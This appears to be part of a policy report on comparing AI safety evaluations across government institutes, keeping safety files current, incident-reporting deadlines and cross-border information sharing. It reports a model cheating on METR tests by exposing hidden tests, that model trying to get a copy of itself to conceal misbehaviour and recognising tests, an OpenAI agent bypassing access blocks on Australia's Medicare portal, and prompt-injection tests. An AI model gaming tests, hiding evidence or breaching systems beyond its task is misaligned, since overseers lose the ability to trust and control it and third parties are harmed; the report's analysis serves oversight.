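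Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. An authority ranking models needs Standard scores. If it wants to know whether a product could be dangerous, the Provider Adapter score is usually more relevant, because customers and attackers may have those features too.

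### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation creates a similar conflict between a fair comparison and a realistic one. For its shorter hacking tasks, UK AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that results obtained with this limit and a simple harness understate what the models can do. UK AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare new models with old ones.

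Without the budget limit, UK AISI can't calculate time horizons for recent models because they succeed too often. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and the sixth on every attempt without it. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget, so a low limit probably understates their lead over older models.

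Time horizons from different testers are easy to misread because they can be based on different tasks and success rates. UK AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. METR's best-known figures are for software tasks at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. Even for the same model and tasks, the 50% horizon would be longer than the 80% horizon, because models fail more often as tasks get longer.

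Growth rates are easier to compare than the horizons themselves. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the 80% horizon for hacking had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data at the same reliability. If one tester's method halves every horizon, the doubling time stays the same. The similar doubling times are therefore decent evidence of a trend, but they don't show that the two testers' horizons are interchangeable.

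### What counts as a success

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR could score these attempts in three ways. Suppose a model tries ten tasks, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. On METR's real tasks the choice mattered far more:

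| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating attempts as failures assumes the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which may be false. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, though finding the loophole may itself show a worrying skill.

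METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities weren't far beyond those of other leading models. It relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, so an authority that received only METR's test results couldn't have reached that conclusion. METR also thinks the instructions in a test can affect how often a model cheats. Two institutes could therefore use the same scoring rule and get different results because one told the model more firmly not to exploit bugs.

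### Different checkpoints and too few attempts

UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, UK AISI reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint. Both checkpoints had the same name, so a reader who ignored the checkpoint might think UK AISI had contradicted itself.

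It would also be a mistake to conclude that the newer checkpoint is twice as good at this attack. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well, and it works better than the simplest formula when there are few attempts. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96, then:

- centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)
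- margin = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 of 10, the centre is 0.356 and the margin is 0.248, which gives an interval of about 11% to 60%. For 6 of 10, the centre is 0.572 and the margin is 0.260, which gives an interval of about 31% to 83%. An underlying success rate of 45% would fit both results.

Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so it helps to test the difference directly. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time if the checkpoints were equally capable. UK AISI would need roughly 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%, which would be expensive at up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

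The newer Mythos checkpoint is probably stronger than the April one because it also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the April checkpoint had never completed it. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. By the same arithmetic, this result alone can't show that GPT-5.5 is weaker than the newer Mythos checkpoint.

A record that includes partial progress gives more information from the same number of attempts. The April checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Counting steps distinguishes an attempt that failed at the last step from one that failed at the first, although the steps may not be equally difficult.

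### Language and translation

A difference in results between languages can come from the safeguards, the model's ability or the translation. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of AI agents that included prompt injections. The agent had a harmless task, but a file or website it read contained instructions to steal data or money.

In tests for leaks of sensitive information, one model's pass rate was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that this was because the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. Tools failed more often in Farsi, and the model often got only halfway through harmful tasks that it finished in English. The team expects such models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

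Translating a test for agents also means translating parts of its software. If a translator changes a person's name in the task but not in the tool that looks the person up, the tool can fail. In one Hindi task, an agent failed because it translated the names into English, while another kept the original names and succeeded. A lower score in Hindi could therefore be due to how the tool matches text, and a reader couldn't tell this from the score alone.

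### Models that recognise a test

Some agents in the same exercise noticed that their surroundings were simulated. One agreed to create a fake identity and apply for a social security number, then warned that people should use such simulations responsibly. In the English tests, the testers saw at least two such cases with one model and five with the other. The agents might have refused if they had thought the request was real, so the test may have made them look less safe than they are.

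The opposite error is more worrying, because a model that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this behaviour was obvious enough to detect. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to hide it.

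A model's recognition that it is being tested can raise or lower its score, so a reader can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a few points. More realistic tools may help, but if the model behaves better in a realistic test, the reason could still be that it has become better at hiding signs that it recognises the test.

### What the joint exercises tested

The international network of government testing institutes has published three joint exercises. The United States, the UK and Singapore led a pilot in November 2024, which included results in Swahili and Yoruba, according to Adan and colleagues. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The third, in July 2025, had two parts:

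| | February 2025: conversations | July 2025: fraud and leaks | July 2025: hacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight | One larger closed model and one smaller open-weight model, unnamed | Two open-source models, unnamed |
| Languages | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu | Not compared |
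| Tasks | About 700 questions on crime, privacy, copyright and attacks on safeguards | 156 tasks per language for agents with simulated tools | 119 tasks from two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode |
| Who ran the models | Singapore; Japan and Australia ran separate tests in Japanese and Mandarin | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office |
| What differed between teams | Slight differences in the systems that ran the models | France used another model and new instructions for the AI judge; South Korea varied randomness and model size | Randomness, attempts, token limits, instructions and tools |

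Singapore ran the main tests in every language for the first two columns. This made the languages easier to compare, but showed little about whether different institutes would get the same result. The hacking tests came closer to testing this, because three institutes started from the same settings and then changed one setting at a time.

In those hacking tests, the choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Both models did far worse on Cybench than on Intercode, while changing the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Authorities that used different benchmarks could therefore get very different results even if everything else matched. Small differences in the wording of instructions probably wouldn't prevent them from comparing results on the same benchmark, at least for models like these.

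Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million also added almost no successes, because the older models mostly wasted the extra tokens or stopped early. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview, by contrast, kept improving up to 100 million tokens. An authority therefore can't choose a suitable limit for a new model by copying one from an old test.

The teams found that going beyond about five attempts per task did little to reduce uncertainty further. The 42 attempts calculated for Mythos Preview were for a single task, "The Last Ones", whereas the joint test had many different tasks. Repetition still mattered for some measures. On 57% of the Intercode tasks, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, and for the other model the figure was 49%. If a record counted a task as solved after one success in ten attempts, its score would be much higher than the average success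 rate.

Marking caused larger disagreements. Vij and colleagues reported that the AI judge in the second exercise disagreed with human markers most often in Japanese, on 18.9% of answers. The third exercise used two judges, and disagreement ranged across languages from 15% to 36% for one and from 23% to 41% for the other. Agents produce long records of actions, and the judges often missed harm that an agent had done before it stopped to ask a question.

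The pass rate in the third exercise is also hard to interpret, because an agent failed if it helped with a crime, refused a harmless request or couldn't operate a tool. The French team therefore recommended looking at the pass rate separately for each kind of task.

The joint report on the third exercise is itself inconsistent. Its statistical analysis finds that model E did worse when its answers were more random, but its recommendations attribute this to model F. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* also attributes it to model F. The statistical analysis is probably correct, because a separate analysis in the report agrees with it. The Canadian chapter also gives one model's English pass rate as 57.1%, while the French chapter gives it as 60%. An authority would need the individual results to find out which rate is right.

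The institutes changed their methods between and during exercises. After the second, they added another AI judge, translated the instructions for the models and judges, and had people mark more than whether an answer was safe. They also kept the judges' verdicts off the main marking sheet so that the verdicts would influence the human markers less, though the markers could still consult them. During the third exercise, they rewrote the judges' instructions, which had described only failures, to define success as well.

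### Where the institutes agree

Members of the network met in San Diego in late 2025 to discuss what they had learned. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they design or run it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- match the settings to the purpose, such as measuring a model's best performance or its performance in normal use
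- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately, including the elicitation
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- report uncertainty and test under realistic conditions
- consider different languages and cultures

These points are sensible, but following them doesn't make results comparable. One institute could measure Astra's best performance while another gives every model the same simple harness. Both would be following the third point but would report very different scores. The points do help a reader find out why two results differ.

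The members left five questions open: whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to prioritise when money and staff are short, how much to share about dangerous abilities, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone. The question about templates matters most for comparison. A rigid template makes it easier to set records side by side, but may have no place for the detail that explains an unusual test.

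### Should authorities use the same tests?

If every institute ran the same tasks with the same harness and scoring rule, a small institute could compare its result directly with one from the UK. A common test would remove the largest source of disagreement in the hacking exercise, which was the choice of tasks. It would also help authorities that can't afford to design their own tests.

But developers would have a strong reason to train for a test that many governments use. The tasks might also end up in the training data by accident. Either way, a model could learn to refuse the test's dangerous requests without becoming safer when somebody phrases them differently. The joint exercises relied heavily on public tasks, which are suitable for research into testing methods but are a poor basis for an official threshold.

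Every authority would also share the test's weaknesses. The AI judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so ten authorities using the same judge could get matching results in Kiswahili that all contained the same error. Adan and colleagues point out that the institutes best placed to notice these errors had the least control over the marking tools. India had no member institute, although the exercise included Telugu and Hindi.

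A common test can also become too easy before governments agree to replace it. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in UK AISI's short suite on every attempt, even with the token limit, so an authority can't use those tasks to tell whether the next model is better.

The best arrangement is probably a small common test alongside private tests that each authority designs and changes regularly. The common test would show whether two authorities get the same result from the same model. If they do, a later disagreement between their private tests is more likely to come from the tasks. If a new model does much better on the common test but no better on the private ones, the authorities should suspect that its developer trained it for the common test.

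### A rule for reading two records

A reader should first check whether the existing records contain enough information to remove the difference. If they don't, the reader should check whether someone could remove it by rerunning the models under the same conditions. If neither is possible, the reader shouldn't rank the scores.

| What a reader can do | Differences this covers |
| --- | --- |
| Correct the figures | Scoring rules, excluded answers and human or AI marking, if the record includes individual answers; a higher token limit, if it includes the tokens used |
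| Ask for a shared rerun | Harness, checkpoint, tools, instructions, translation, too few attempts, or a token limit that was too low |
| Compare only in words | Different abilities or task sets, signs that a model recognised the test, or a model or task that nobody can run again |

Correcting for differences between tests leaves some questions unanswered. The hacking teams used their logs to calculate how many attempts would have succeeded with smaller token budgets. A reader could do the same to compare a 100-million-token test with a 2.5-million-token one, but couldn't use the smaller test to work out how the model would have done with the larger budget. Applying METR's usual rule to two models that both cheated would put their results on the same scale. To find out whether either model could have solved the tasks honestly, someone would have to fix the loopholes and test the models again.

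A rerun should start with a model that both institutes have already tested, and both should use the same checkpoint and settings. If their results differ by more than chance would explain, there is a problem with the test setup or scoring, and it is too early to compare different models. The institutes also need to agree on the number of attempts beforehand, so that neither stops as soon as it gets a result it likes.

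For the remaining cases, a comparison in words can still be useful. Suppose one institute reports that a model broke into a simulated company network, and another reports that a different model found serious flaws in real software. The authority can't tell from those results which model is more dangerous, but it can say that both need strong safeguards against misuse for hacking.

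## Updating files after model changes and incidents

An authority can read a test result correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion if the company has changed the model since the test. A safety file goes stale when nobody corrects a claim that is no longer true or turns out never to have been true.

### What makes a file go stale

In its master file, the Californian company guarantees that its model refuses at least 98% of dangerous requests. If the company trains the model further to make it better at programming, the new checkpoint may refuse more or fewer of these requests than the old one, so the company has to repeat the refusal test and judge which other tests to repeat. An authority can't tell from the name alone which checkpoint it has, as with the two versions of Mythos Preview.

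Stronger tools can change what a model does without changing its weights, so comparing weight hashes wouldn't reveal the difference. If the Korean telecoms company gave its assistant the kind of memory that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the capability evaluations in the master file might understate what the assistant can do.

Removing a safeguard may affect one local file or all of them. If the company switches off the filter for a Japanese laboratory, only the Japanese file changes. If it removes the filter everywhere, every local file that assumed the filter was on needs a new argument.

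A new evaluation result can undermine a claim even when the model has not changed. If Japan's institute finds a phrasing that gets past the safeguards, the weakness was probably there from the start, and authorities that relied on the claim may have to revisit earlier decisions. A serious incident can also undermine a claim, but it may take longer to work out which claim was false.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists most of these events as examples of grounds for updating a model report. Removing a safeguard would also count if it materially undermined the company's justification for the release, though the chapter doesn't list that example. Near misses count too, as do incidents involving a similar model, including another company's.

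### Deadlines for updates and incidents

| | After a model changes | Regular updates | After an incident | What starts the incident clock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code | Updated model report finished before a planned change reaches the market | Model report every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions; framework assessment every 12 months | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
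| California, SB 53 | New transparency report by the release of a substantially modified model | Framework review every year; summary of internal-use risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The company discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much as in California | Disclosure statement every two years | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The company determines that an incident happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe it |
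| South Korea (draft notice) | One month after a material change or new risk | Every year | 7 days | The incident |

The Californian figures come from the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and New York's incident deadlines come from IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The law firm Baker Botts took South Korea's deadlines from a draft notice, so the final deadlines may differ. If the Korean deadline runs from the incident rather than its discovery, a company could miss it before learning of the incident.

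The EU Code is strict about planned changes, but its deadline for discovered problems is vague. The company should update its model report within a "reasonable amount of time", then give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving the update internally. A company that argued for two months about whether a weakness was serious could therefore still meet the five-day deadline, though it might struggle to show that two months was reasonable.

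SB 53 doesn't expressly require a company to correct a transparency report when new evidence undermines it. The company must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified model, and it describes in its framework how it decides what counts as substantial. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons for the change.

### Getting a correction to every copy

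None of these rules appears to make a company tell one country about a correction that it has filed in another. With a master file, the company could do so routinely. Suppose Japan's institute reports the phrasing that gets past the safeguards:

1. The company reproduces the result. The same day, it marks the refusal claim as under review and gives the master file a new version number.
2. It looks up which local files rely on the claim. The EU and Korean files do, and someone in Paris or Seoul could also write in Japanese.
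3. It sends every authority the same short notice, with the affected claim, both version numbers and what to assume for now. The notice leaves out the wording of the attack.
4. Each authority confirms that a named person has read the notice, and the company phones any authority that doesn't.
5. The company fixes the safeguard, repeats the test, and restores or replaces the claim. It keeps the old version so that authorities can check what they relied on earlier.

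The EU Code already requires a version number, a date and a list of changes with every update, so the first step adds little work. The second step is possible only if each local file records which common claims it uses.

### Dynamic safety cases

In a dynamic safety case, the company attaches a measurement to each important assumption and decides in advance which value would show that the assumption has failed. It monitors the measurements while people use the model, and if one reaches that value, the company reopens the part of the argument that depends on the assumption. The EU Code has a similar requirement. A company must update its model report if a condition occurs that it had listed as defeating its justification, but the Code doesn't require it to monitor a specific indicator for each condition.

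For the Korean assistant, the indicators might be:

| Assumption | Indicator | Reopen the claim if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The filter is on | Share of answers that pass through it | The share falls below 100% |
| The partner's instructions haven't changed | Hash of the instructions | The hash changes |
| The model refuses at least 98% of dangerous requests | Failures in a fresh random set of 500 test requests each week | There are 10 or more failures |

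The last limit involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed drops in the refusal rate. At the measured refusal rate of 99%, the model would fail to refuse about 5 of the 500 requests in a typical week. Chance alone would produce 10 or more failures in about 3% of weeks, which means one or two false alarms a year. If the true refusal rate fell to 97%, the chance of an alarm each week would be about 93%. Raising the limit to 12 would reduce false alarms to about one every four years, but it would also lower the weekly chance of noticing the fall to about 82%.

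Indicators only cover what the company thought to measure. A company could have perfect figures on how often its model refuses dangerous requests and still learn nothing about an agent that breaks into a server while working on a harmless question, which is roughly what happened in Australia.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got around blocks on a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November. OpenAI told the government by email that the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese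 said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

The news took three months to reach his office, delayed at each stage for a different reason. The dates are in Australian time, and it was still 18 June in California when the breach happened.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
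| OpenAI detects the breach | 19 June to 12 August | About 8 weeks |
| OpenAI notifies the agency that runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | About 4 weeks |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of agent runs. It began the review after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Without that attack, the Medicare breach might have gone unnoticed for longer. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but may have found it earlier, in which case detection took less time and notification took more than if it found the breach on that date.

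ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it spent the next four weeks "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI then emailed a public inbox for security tips. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the inbox attracted hoaxes and that staff checked it once a day. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

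Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only on 19 September, after a ministerial staffer suggested telling it because "we will get asked when they were advised". The agency had concentrated on verifying and fixing the flaw, which was sensible for protecting the portal but left out the institute best placed to consider what the breach meant for AI safety.

A direct contact would have been an easy way to shorten this last stage. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, although OpenAI said it had internal response plans. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it had a 24-hour communication protocol and points of contact at government agencies.

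### Would any existing duty have helped Canberra?

Probably none would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government. Australia doesn't yet have a dedicated AI safety law, and an official briefing described the breach as having no regulatory implications.

Under SB 53, most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's own controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare agent got around the Australian government's blocks, and nobody was hurt. New York's law wasn't in force at the time.

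The EU Code comes closest, with its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But Australian officials rated the impact as low, and lawyers could dispute whether the Act covers an internal model. Any report would also have gone to the AI Office, which would have had to pass it on.

Even so, a similar Australian duty could have brought the news weeks earlier. Counting from 12 August, a report would have been due by 15 August under New York's 72-hour deadline, 17 August under the EU's five-day deadline, 19 August under South Korea's seven-day deadline if it ran from discovery, and 27 August under California's 15-day deadline. The email arrived two weeks after the last of these dates.

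Faster detection would have helped more. If OpenAI had found the breach within a week and still taken four weeks to send the email, it would have arrived around 25 July. An incident-reporting deadline that starts on discovery can't speed up discovery, so authorities would need to separately require developers to monitor agents with internet access, perhaps with a limit on how long their logs may go unreviewed.

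### Claims to reopen in other countries

An authority elsewhere that held a safety case from OpenAI should have asked about three claims, if the case made them:

- Agents stop when an outside system refuses them access.
- Internal tests don't affect anyone outside the company.
- The company quickly notices when an agent exceeds its task.

The last claim may matter most, because control arguments often rely on someone noticing a failure in time to act. All three claims depend on how OpenAI trains and monitors its agents, so they belong in the master file. The breach weakened them in Europe and Korea as much as in Australia. An authority wouldn't need to reopen claims about biological weapons or Japanese-language safeguards. The breach also doesn't show that the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models fail, because the agent lacked them.

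Other signatories of the EU Code might also have had to update their reports if their models were similar enough. They couldn't have done so until they heard about the breach, which Albanese announced only in late September.

### One form for incidents

The OECD has a common reporting framework for AI incidents. It works as a shared set of fields, so that people in different countries describe an incident by answering the same questions, such as what happened and who was harmed. In draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) aimed to align the AI Act's incident monitoring with this framework wherever possible. The guidance didn't cover the separate duty for general-purpose models, for which the Code has its own list. The Code and California still ask for different things:

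| Field | EU Code, first report | California | Plausible entry for Medicare in mid-August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Start and end | Yes | 18 June |
| Harm and victim | Yes | No | Non-public files on a government portal; no patient records found |
| What happened | Chain of events | Short, plain statement | The agent got around blocks on the portal |
| Model | Yes | Only whether the incident involved internal use | Internal research model |
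| Response, taken and recommended | Yes | No | Tell the agency to fix the flaw |
| Why it qualifies | No | Yes | It may not |
| Root cause | In a later report | No | Under investigation |

Neither list has a separate field for the countries affected. A Californian official reading a report would learn that a victim was Australian only if the company mentioned it in the plain statement. A common form should include this field so the recipient can see which other governments may need to know.

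### Early notices and verified ones

New York's 72-hour deadline was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations over its law, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

The Medicare case supports an early deadline. The portal stayed online for almost five weeks after OpenAI documented the breach, during which someone else could have used the same flaw. The agency did its own checks after the email, so OpenAI's four weeks of validation saved it little work.

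But OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If the review had produced one false alarm per million runs and OpenAI had reported each one, governments would have received thousands of worthless notices. Staff who already deal with hoaxes would soon have learned to ignore the notices. An early notice can also damage a company's reputation over something that never happened.

The strength of evidence needed for a notice should depend on what the recipient will do with it. Operators of exposed systems can start checks based on a plausible suspicion, so they should hear first and privately. An authority deciding whether to withdraw its acceptance of a safety case needs stronger evidence and can usually wait for it, unless people are in danger.

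OpenAI's September 2026 reporting framework, which covers publication, puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track". Delaying publication makes sense because outsiders shouldn't read about a flaw before its owner has fixed it, but that is no reason to delay a private warning to the owner.

The EU Code handles uncertainty best. It requires a first report on reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm, and the company records what it doesn't yet know. The company adds the missing details at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then files a final report within 60 days. In California, a company that learns more after its first report may amend it but doesn't have to, so a mistaken early notice could stay uncorrected.

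## What one authority may pass to another

A company that finds a weakness can send the same correction to every authority. But authorities also hold material that the company never sent abroad, such as its answers to confidential questions, or didn't write, such as an institute's own test results. Before one authority sends any of this to another, it has to know who owns the information, whether a law or contract permits the transfer, what the recipient may use the information for, and whether the recipient may pass it on.

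### A model report held in Brussels

Suppose South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT asks the EU AI Office for its copy of the Californian company's model report. The company owns the trade secrets in the report, and an outside evaluator may have rights in the test results attached to it. The AI Office owns only its own assessment, which it could share more easily than the company's text, as long as the assessment doesn't reveal the trade secrets.

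Article 78 of the AI Act governs whether the report can leave the EU, and by default it requires confidentiality. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, everyone who applies the Act should keep what they obtain confidential and protect trade secrets, national security and legal proceedings. Articles 53 and 55 extend this duty to the documents that developers of general-purpose models provide.

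Article 78 also allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the exchange is necessary and consistent with the relevant international agreements. The two sides must also have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed many parts of the Act in July but did not change this article.

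The Korean ministry is a regulator, so it could receive the report if it had such an arrangement with the EU. Japan's testing institute and its UK counterpart might not qualify even with one, because Article 78 refers to regulatory authorities and neither institute has the power to regulate. The AI Office could interpret "regulatory authorities" broadly, but its officials have little reason to do so if they would be blamed for a leak.

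The Omnibus gives the AI Office new powers to investigate certain AI systems, including apps that a company builds on its own model, but the Office may use information collected under these powers only for the purpose of the AI Act. Sending inspection findings to Seoul so that the ministry can enforce Korean law looks like a different purpose. Asking Seoul whether a fault has also appeared there, so that the AI Office can deal with it in Europe, would be easier to defend.

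Information sent in the other direction may spread further than its sender expects. National authorities in the EU can also request a developer's technical documentation, under the text of Article 53 reproduced by Better Regulation, a legal information service. When the AI Office uses outside experts to monitor an app, the Omnibus requires it to share their findings with the relevant national authorities.

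The company may see some of the information too. In a case about its app, it has a right to read the AI Office's file, under negotiated terms. The right doesn't cover confidential information or the internal documents of EU and national authorities, but the Office may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. A Japanese institute that sent the Office the wording of an attack therefore couldn't be sure of keeping it from the company. Disclosure may do no harm, since the company has to fix the weakness anyway, but it would matter much more if the institute had learned of the weakness from one of the company's employees.

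### Reports filed in California

Under California's SB 53, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may send reports of critical safety incidents to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the same list. Before sending a report, the state must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

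SB 53's list of permitted recipients includes no foreign authority. The law doesn't expressly forbid sending a report abroad, but officials would normally read such a list as complete. If a company reported an incident with an Australian victim, California could share the report with the US federal government, which would then have to decide whether to tell the Australian government. SB 53 sets no conditions on what the federal government does with its copy.

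The rules are tighter for summaries of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models. These summaries aren't among the reports that California may pass on, and its Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Yet foreign authorities may know least about unreleased models inside Californian companies.

Information can enter California more easily. The Governor of California (2025) announced a mechanism for companies and the public to report potential incidents, and staff at a foreign institute could probably use it. But the state must review reports from developers and can choose whether to review those from the public, so a serious warning from a foreign institute could go unread.

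From 2027 the office must also write an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, using anonymised and combined information. A foreign authority could learn from it that a certain kind of incident is becoming more common, but not whether a model on sale in its own country was involved.

### Test results obtained under a contract

When an institute gets access to a model by agreement with the company, that agreement determines what the institute can share, even from a test report it wrote itself. The agreement might treat the test scores as the institute's property, as the company's confidential information, or as something both must agree to release. If it doesn't mention foreign authorities, a cautious lawyer will advise against sending them anything.

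At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including their "respective home governments or appointed body". Belfield (2025) examines this promise in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*. The promise doesn't guarantee other governments access. A Californian company's home government is the US government, so Japan and the EU would have to persuade the company to appoint them too.

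*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) describes one precedent. In 2024 the UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with its American counterpart under an agreement between the two governments. But those results went to the developer's own government, which is the easiest case. Sharing an American company's results with the Kenyan government would be harder for the UK institute to negotiate.

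### Freedom of information and classified documents

Each copy of a document is subject to the disclosure law of the country that receives it. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's Public Records Act, but the federal government would need its own exemption to withhold its copies. Companies have recent reason to consider this, because the Australian government released its correspondence about the Medicare breach within two months of announcing the breach.

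Officials in both the US and the UK can withhold information to protect national security, but the US exemption covers only classified information. British law also has an exemption for confidential information received from another government, although officials must weigh it against the public interest in disclosure. Marking a document "confidential" doesn't override the recipient's disclosure law, so the sender should ask beforehand which exemption the recipient would rely on.

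Classification protects material more strongly and limits who can read it. The US has three levels (confidential, secret and top secret), the UK has three and the EU has four. Pistillo and Stix thought the UK institute most likely marked developers' information "official-sensitive-commercial", the lowest British level with two warnings added. EU agreements with the UK and the US require a recipient to protect classified material at an equivalent level, show it only to people with security clearance, and get written approval before passing it on.

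These agreements already set rules for use and onward sharing, which most AI arrangements leave unsettled. Governments outside them are at a disadvantage. If the UK classified a finding as secret, an institute without cleared staff and secure rooms couldn't receive it, even if the dangerous model was on sale in its country.

When a partner isn't allowed to read a full classified report, intelligence agencies can send only the tearline, the part that gives the report's substance without revealing sources or methods. A tearline for an AI report might include which model has a weakness and what to check, but leave out how the testers found it.

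### Thurnherr's three categories

The law mostly determines what an authority may send, but it provides much less guidance on what would be wise to send. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes two questions that the British and American institutes could ask before sharing information with the international network of testing institutes. The first is whether the information is potentially sensitive or proprietary. The second is whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security.

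If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information by default. If either answer is yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might still tell a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case. Thurnherr sorts the main kinds of information like this:

- **Share:** lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluations and risk management, testing software such as Inspect, and definitions of an AI incident
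- **Decide case by case:** early research, forecasts of capabilities, detailed test methods, and test results once the model is on the market
- **Withhold from the network:** results and access before release, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, and secrets such as model weights

A test result stays in the last group until release, when it moves to the middle group, because an earlier leak could help the developer's competitors and damage the developer's trust in the institute. But a warning is most useful to a foreign authority before release, when there is still time to test the safeguards in its own language.

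### Pistillo and Stix's zones

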